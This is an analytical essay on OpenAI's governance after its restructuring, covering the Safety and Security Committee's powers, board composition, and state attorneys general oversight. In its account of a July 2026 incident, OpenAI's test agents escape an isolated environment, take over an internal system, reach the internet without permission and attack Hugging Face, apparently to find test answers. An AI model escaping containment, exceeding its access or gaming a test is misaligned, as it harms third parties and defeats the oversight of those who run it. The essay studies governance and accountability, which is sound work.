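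The SSC has grown stronger. When OpenAI (2024) set it up that May, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave the committee, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release.

Under the 2025 agreements, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may observe the board's meetings. The exact limits of the committee's authority are hard to know because they depend on a September 2024 board document and a contract with the company, neither of which OpenAI has published.

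The company must also lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain major changes, including selling important assets or creating a new class of shares that could elect directors. This should protect the Foundation's control if OpenAI sells shares to the public.

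The agreements still leave the charity with less power than it had in 2023. The restructuring ended OpenAI's promise that the charity would govern AGI once the company built it, as well as the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

### Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the July attack.

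OpenAI's choice of Christiano as a director counts against the view that it only wanted reassuring publicity, though the timing looks defensive. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit research centre on the subject. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano can also observe the company's board meetings without a vote. Both directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can therefore hear what managers tell the company's board, and they owe no duty to the company's stockholders.

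Christiano is a senior adviser at a US government body that tests AI models, where he has agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. This deals with the conflict of interest, but OpenAI's most qualified safety overseer still has another job.

### Two delays and some requests for data

The best evidence that the committee works is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

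There is no sign that the old board ever delayed a model. Requesting data is also a sensible way for the committee to use its power, because it can ask for a missing test result without accusing anyone or threatening the chief executive. Kolter had an interest in making the committee look effective, but he was speaking under oath and gave a specific number.

However, OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay could have been anything from a three-day wait for a document to two months spent fixing a dangerous flaw. OpenAI's lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, since the company may respect the committee or may never have received a demanding request from it.

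### A grantmaker without oversight staff

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the announced hires work on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. The company may have lent analysts to the SSC, but the agreement governing such help is not public.

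At the same trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders no longer saw the nonprofit as an overseer.

The question was about research, and Taylor was right that the company does it. But as chair of both boards, he could have mentioned that a Foundation committee can stop a release. In October 2026, the front page of the OpenAI Foundation's website also left out any oversight of the company and presented three grant programmes. A front page is weak evidence, though, and the Foundation did explain the SSC's role when it announced Christiano's appointment.

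The lack of staff is a more serious concern than anything Taylor said. The old board also lacked staff, but the charity owned about $20 million then, and the Foundation now has more than $160 billion. Hiring ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost about a quarter of what the Foundation gave in grants in 2025.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. The AI agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened.

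The table sets the main events beside what is publicly known about the SSC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | The SSC's part |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Not public |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to a test but advise that they need not stop it | Not public |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, repairs it and resumes testing | Not public |
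| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Not public |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, links it to the attack and announces it | Oversees OpenAI's review |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings | Part of the process for reviewing the investigation and the remedies |

OpenAI emphasises that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. It also says the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not understand how important the agents' messages were. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack.

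The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Not For Private Gain took most of its facts from OpenAI. The flaws may have been new, but OpenAI already had evidence that its agents were getting around their limits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded from OpenAI's findings that the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI partly concedes this. It wrote in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in a technical report published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have".

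Not For Private Gain goes further and lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The evidence for this is weaker. Directors can breach that duty only by making a decision, and the advice against stopping the test on 27 June came from on-call staff. It isn't clear who approved the restart on 7 July. Careless testing does not show that any director put profit first, but it may show that the important safety decisions never reached a director, which would be just as worrying.

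### What could the committee have done?

If OpenAI had told the SSC on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal system, the committee would have had two days before testing resumed and six before the attack. Its few part-time directors could have asked for a pause in that time, but they would have had to understand the problem better than the leaders handling it. A report in late May would have given them about six weeks.

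Setting a rule in advance would have been more practical. The committee could have required staff to stop any test in which an agent left its environment and to report it to Kolter within a day. Directors could have written such a rule without knowing how the agents got out.

The power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. The agreements also put model development under the SSC's oversight, but the only drastic step they mention is halting a release. Whether the committee can also stop a test or a training run is not public. This is a serious gap if models can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them.

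The committee could also have checked whether OpenAI's safety rules were up to date. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it had promised to review the framework at least once a year. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months. It still described the company as it was before the restructuring and did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

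The framework also had no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level of danger it defines. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it decided that its next major model, Astra, might already have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework and chosen not to change it, but a director doesn't need technical knowledge to notice that a policy is out of date.

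### What happened after the attack

The committee became more visible once the attack was public. OpenAI (2026) said that the SSC was overseeing its review and that staff were regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a statement in which OpenAI repeated that the SSC was overseeing the review. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack.

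OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and promised to rewrite its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. It would be useful to know whether the SSC ordered the pause and approved the restart, or only heard about them from managers.

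OpenAI's technical report mentions the SSC only briefly in its closing discussion of remedies. OpenAI describes four changes there to how it responds to incidents, including clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a test. None of them specifies when staff must notify the SSC.

The committee was also an awkward choice to oversee the review, because one question was whether the committee had failed. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the models behaved as they did. An equally independent account of what the directors knew would be just as useful.

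OpenAI released Astra in early September, about six weeks after it disclosed the attack. The SSC has the final say on such releases, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

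The committee may have seen those assessments privately and had good reasons to let the release go ahead. Without the assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee examined Astra closely or gave way to commercial pressure. Christiano joined only after the release, so the release is not evidence of how the committee acts with Christiano on it.

The number of incidents the committee has heard about also matters. California has since sued the Foundation and the company, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases were probably minor, but a committee responsible for safety should know the total and have read about the worst of them.

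In November OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. This could partly make up for the Foundation's lack of staff, especially if the assessors can take their findings to the SSC without going through managers.

### The first annual report

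The agreements require OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report should have appeared around late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The exact deadline may be arguable, but a delay is especially bad for this report because it would cover the year of the Hugging Face attack.

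Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC has used its authority, what staff and money it has, and how it learned of safety incidents. OpenAI could answer these questions without revealing how its models work. Anthropic's public benefit report shows that a competing laboratory can publish something similar.

Christiano has written that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The public evidence about the Safety and Security Committee that meets this standard consists mainly of a few sentences of Kolter's testimony.

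### How the new board compares with the old one

The board's expertise has improved the most. The new board has two AI safety researchers, a former head of the National Security Agency and an experienced corporate lawyer. The old one included an AI scientist, Ilya Sutskever, but he worked for the company he was overseeing.

The directors probably get better information about new models too. In 2022 directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but managers now brief the SSC on safety tests before major releases. The Hugging Face attack suggests that information about testing and training may be much less reliable, though the committee may have heard the early warnings and failed to act.

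The board also has more time. If its ten outside directors each work five hours a week, as OpenAI estimated in 2024, they work a total of 50 hours a week, compared with nine hours in the summer of 2023. Fifty hours is only slightly more than one full-time job, and four of the ten also run companies.

The board's independence is harder to judge. Altman is now the only manager on the board, which makes it easier for the directors to discuss him freely. But most of them have business ties to OpenAI or its market, and nine of the 11 have a second duty to consider stockholders. On balance, the current directors may be less independent than the three outsiders who voted to dismiss Altman.

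The new directors' motive to challenge management is also less certain. The old board was willing to confront Altman despite serious consequences for itself. The new one has had no known public disagreement with him, perhaps because he has given it less reason to object. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold, gives its directors a reason to favour speed. The money would go to the Foundation, not to them, so it probably tempts them less than a personal stake would.

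The new board's power is narrower than the old one's but seems easier to use, since the SSC has delayed models at least twice. Nobody knows whether the board could dismiss Altman and make the decision last.

### Did pay make the difference?

OpenAI began paying all its outside directors in 2024, soon after most of the old board had left. It also added several new directors and created the SSC that year. The attorneys general added their conditions a year later. Because these changes came close together at a single organisation, there is no way to separate the effect of paying directors from everything else.

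D'Angelo's case comes closest to a test of whether pay improves oversight, because he served for years without pay before receiving $140,000 in 2024. But the public cannot see how often he attended meetings or what questions he asked in either period. Even if he became more active, the shock of November 2023 could explain the change as well as the pay could.

The SSC's authority explains the delays more directly than the fees do. Managers must submit major models to a committee that can say no, and the old board had no such committee. Pay may have helped OpenAI recruit its members or persuaded them to spend longer on the work, but there is no direct evidence of either. The fees would have made no difference in July 2026 if nobody had told the directors that the agents were escaping.

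## Can attorneys general make up for a weak board?

State attorneys general can reshape a charity's large transactions and sue it after something goes wrong, but they rarely have the staff or information to supervise a board from month to month. In 2025, OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and the two states won important concessions. Less than nine months later, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and California sued under laws that apply equally to companies that no charity controls.

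### Why the job falls to the states

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and American courts have generally refused to let members of the public sue them. The concern is that almost anyone could claim to benefit from a charity with a broad purpose, so its directors might face endless lawsuits. Donors usually cannot sue either, unless they reserved that right when they made the gift. A fellow director often can, but few people want to sue their colleagues.

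Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by the voters of a state of about a million people, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries in court. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The Internal Revenue Service, by contrast, exists to protect the tax system. It can tax excessive pay or withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but it cannot replace directors who ignored a warning or order a board to test an AI model more thoroughly. The legal scholar Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer called the whole arrangement "fragmented oversight" in a 2016 article. When the work is divided, each authority may assume another is watching.

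Attorneys general have four main tools, though the details vary by state.

| Tool | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Subpoenas can compel a charity to hand over documents and answer questions | A charity can delay or supply very little |
| Court orders | A judge can stop a practice or make people repay misused money | The state has to prove its case |
| Removal of directors | New people can take over a badly run board | Courts usually reserve it for serious misconduct |
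| Conditions on large transactions | The charity changes its plans or rules before a deal closes | Most of the leverage ends when the deal closes |

The duty of care is a lenient standard, so an attorney general who thought OpenAI's board had allowed a dangerous release would have to show more than poor judgement.

Cases can also take years, which would be too long for a dispute over an AI model's release. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit, in August 2020 over its executives' spending. A jury found its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable in February 2024, and that July a judge barred him from paid work there for ten years.

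### Small offices, many charities

Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute surveyed state charity offices for a 2016 report, "State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector". Together, the offices had the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff to oversee more than a million charities. Nearly a third had less than one full-time person for this work, and only about a fifth had ten or more. Offices this small can pursue a fake fundraiser, but they could hardly follow an AI company's safety decisions.

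California is better equipped than most states. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) described the state's charities bureau as active and expected most of the pressure on OpenAI to come from there. But the record in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (US Supreme Court, 2021) indicated that about 60,000 charities renewed their registration in California each year. The state had conducted roughly 540 charity investigations over ten years, or about one a year for every 1,100 renewals. Those figures are now old, but hiring a few more lawyers would not close so wide a gap.

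Delaware does not require charities to register before asking the public for money, so its officials have less routine information about them. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to review OpenAI's plans.

State rules seem to affect how nonprofits behave. "Constraining Managers without Owners" (Desai and Yetman, 2005) scored each state's nonprofit laws and compared the scores with nonprofits' behavior. In states with stronger rules for detecting misconduct, nonprofits spent more on charitable work and paid insiders less. This does not prove that the rules were responsible, because states with strict laws may differ in other ways. The study also concerns money, which appears in a charity's accounts, so its findings may not extend to problems that don't appear there, such as a failed safety test.

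Legal scholars disagree about whether the larger danger is too little enforcement or the wrong kind. Marion Fremont-Smith argued in "Governing Nonprofit Organizations" (2004) that the rules for nonprofits and the means of enforcing them were inadequate. Evelyn Brody worried in "Whose Public?" (2004) that attorneys general might favour local interests or substitute their own judgement for the board's. In 2002, for example, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the Hershey Trust from selling the chocolate company. The intervention pleased the town but left a school's endowment heavily dependent on one business.

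Brody's concern applies to OpenAI as well. The first condition in the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California, and six of the introductory paragraphs praise OpenAI's jobs, growth or ties to the state. Humanity has no obvious interest in which state houses OpenAI's offices. The condition does have one legitimate use, which is to prevent a move that could weaken California's authority over the charity.

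### How OpenAI's plan changed

Delaware Attorney General Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. She disclosed the review in a court brief, according to *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (Mealey's). California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

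Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the charity would have run programmes in areas such as health and education, while the company controlled the AI business. Not For Private Gain points out that this would also have left the attorneys general with almost no oversight of the business, because their charity powers reach a company only through the charity that controls it. The attorneys general were therefore defending their own authority as well as the public's interest.

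Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that in April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged both attorneys general to intervene. OpenAI announced in early May that the charity would stay in control.

Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with the law. It did not take up critics' arguments about how far the office's authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied. Those questions could matter in a future lawsuit because OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, and courts usually apply the law of the state where a corporation is incorporated to its directors' duties. California relies on a statute that also covers charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

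The California and Delaware attorneys general also used the review to raise other problems. In September 2025 they warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers (AP News, *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, 2025). OpenAI's final agreement with California includes a general promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

The charity did better financially than early reports suggested. In January 2025, press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates was 9% to 19% of the company. The charity received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Much of the dollar increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation.

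It is hard to tell how much of the outcome the attorneys general caused. OpenAI may have had its own reason to let the charity choose the company's directors. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. That motive doesn't explain why OpenAI would agree to let a committee of the charity halt a release, or to make directors ignore profit in safety decisions. Those two terms are better evidence of what the attorneys general achieved.

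The attorneys general had leverage largely because OpenAI needed to finish its restructuring. OpenAI had $6.6 billion in funding that depended on it, so even a lawsuit that the states eventually lost could have been very expensive. Once the restructuring closed, OpenAI no longer needed the states to refrain from suing.

### Notice, meetings and experts

The memorandum gives California some continuing rights. The charity must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a serious weakening of the charity's special shares or a move out of California. If OpenAI leaves out required information, the notice does not count. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

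California can hire experts to review transactions that require notice and charge the charity for their work. Jill Horwitz, who studied hospital ownership, told Axios in May 2025 that the organisation should pay for its own oversight because it "has all the money". The memorandum follows that advice in part, making the charity pay for these reviews but not for an engineer to check whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is doing its job.

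Members of the charity's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to meet it every quarter. These meetings could help the state notice a problem before it becomes a scandal. At least two quarterly meetings should have been possible between the restructuring and the July 2026 attack. It isn't publicly known whether they took place or whether OpenAI mentioned the early signs that its agents were escaping.

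Not For Private Gain argues that the new arrangement may bring more supervision in practice than the old one, even though the states' legal authority is narrower. When the charity managed the whole business, an attorney general could in principle question almost any major decision. Now the states' charity powers mainly cover how the charity chooses the company's directors and oversees safety. If the company neglects its public benefit in other ways, the right to sue belongs mainly to its stockholders.

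CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates still had concerns about the deal. One weakness involves OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but according to Not For Private Gain, the promise is not legally binding because it is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation.

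OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta's agreement not to object depends on whether OpenAI gave him complete and accurate information. He might be able to challenge the restructuring if OpenAI had hidden something important, but a court would be reluctant to undo a structure into which investors have since put tens of billions of dollars.

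The company's first annual report on its mission is a simpler test of enforcement. The report appears to be late, and there is no public sign that either state has demanded it.

### The investigations of 2026

Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and had served a subpoena by early October. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's department in Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring.

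Delaware's inquiry could matter more for OpenAI's directors than California's, because their duties arise under Delaware law and Jennings represents the people they are meant to serve. Her office could ask for the SSC's minutes and find out when its members first heard that agents had escaped. There is no public sign yet that it has asked for the minutes.

Other states have no special authority over OpenAI's charity but can still investigate the company. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer protection law after joining several other states in a letter demanding transparency.

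On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it responded to his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

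These are allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some documents. But if the allegations are accurate, the 2025 agreement did not give California the information it needed. The memorandum requires OpenAI to provide "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings, yet Bonta issued subpoenas and then complained to a court about the answers.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

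The complaint relies on two California laws, neither specific to charities. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with a right the community shares, such as public safety. The state has not pleaded that any director breached a duty to the charity.

This choice probably makes the case easier to bring. To prove a breach of charitable duty, California would have to show what the directors knew and why they acted as they did, and OpenAI has not said whether the SSC received the warnings. The state might also have to argue about Delaware law. Under the laws it chose, it can focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

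The nuisance claim may still be difficult. A public nuisance in California must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI could reply that the attack mainly harmed one company. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports the state's answer that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. A court would have to decide whether that risk is enough. Nuisance cases can also be very slow. Local governments in California sued paint companies over lead in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

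California wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the dangerous testing. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could reach a far larger total by counting every customer OpenAI misled. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office has a duty to protect.

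The court order is likely to matter more. A judge could require better isolation of test models, outside monitoring or prompt reports to the state. Such an order would make up for some of the board's weaknesses, but the same directors would remain, with the same business ties and lack of staff.

The case also provides little evidence about whether a charity's control makes an AI company safer to regulate, since California could have brought nearly the same claims against a company that no charity controlled. OpenAI's unusual structure does make a second case possible. The state could still sue over the charity's duties or the 2025 conditions, because the memorandum reserves the state's rights. The complaint also allows for up to 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets a plaintiff add people later.

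Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes seriously the problem of misalignment, or AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend, and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry safety standards. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real systems, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But this does not answer the accusations that OpenAI misled the public and withheld information from the state.

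### Musk v. Altman

The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard arguments about the charity's purpose but never ruled on it. Musk, a co-founder, gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's leaders had held his gifts for a charitable purpose and then broken that trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him take the claim to trial, so the usual rule against lawsuits by donors did not stop him. A member of the public who had given nothing would have had a much weaker case for being allowed to sue.

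Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman reached the jury in 2026: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit one has no right to. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion.

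After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The Daily Journal reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case on this ground because Musk's account of events put his claims within the limit. The jury's verdict was advisory, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims on 18 May. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

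The jurors rejected Musk's timeline but, as Michigan Public reported, did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission. They also did not decide whether Musk had behaved improperly, as OpenAI argued, by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, went too far when he said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts".

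The filing deadline that defeated Musk's lawsuit would not necessarily stop California's attorney general, who has ten years under state law to bring many claims over charitable assets. The longer limit makes sense because an attorney general with a small staff may not discover a breach until years later.

Musk was also an awkward representative of the public, since he owns a competing AI business and would have gained if OpenAI had been forced to unwind its structure. Few other donors could have afforded the case. Still, the trial made more information public than the two state reviews. It produced the former directors' accounts of the old board and Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC. The attorneys general published the conditions they had won but little of the evidence they had gathered.

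### An exception made by publicity

OpenAI is mostly an exception, because few charities attract an open letter from their former employees, a lawsuit from one of the world's richest people and more than a year of attention from two attorneys general. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of Bonta's lawyers besides Bonta, more people than many states have for all their charity work. Bonta and Jennings are also both elected, so scrutinizing a famous company benefits them politically in a way that scrutinizing a badly run local hospital might not.

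The case shows that enforcement can change a charity's structure when the state can delay a pending transaction and has enough money for experts. That achieves less than ongoing supervision would. Pennsylvania had to return to the Hershey Trust repeatedly after their earlier agreements, and California was in court against OpenAI within 13 months of signing an agreement with it.

The states could get more from the OpenAI agreement without new laws. Not For Private Gain has urged them to require the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions, such as approving a model. An investigator could then see what the directors knew at the time, instead of relying on what they remember after an accident. The states could also ask the Foundation to pay for a permanent technical expert who reports to the attorneys general. OpenAI would have to agree, though, and it has less reason to than it did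 in October 2025.

The special powers that attorneys general have over charities would not help much with Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a charity, so those powers probably do not extend to its trustees. A state could still sue the company over unsafe testing or misleading statements, as California has sued OpenAI, but the state would have no obvious way to make the trustees do their job.
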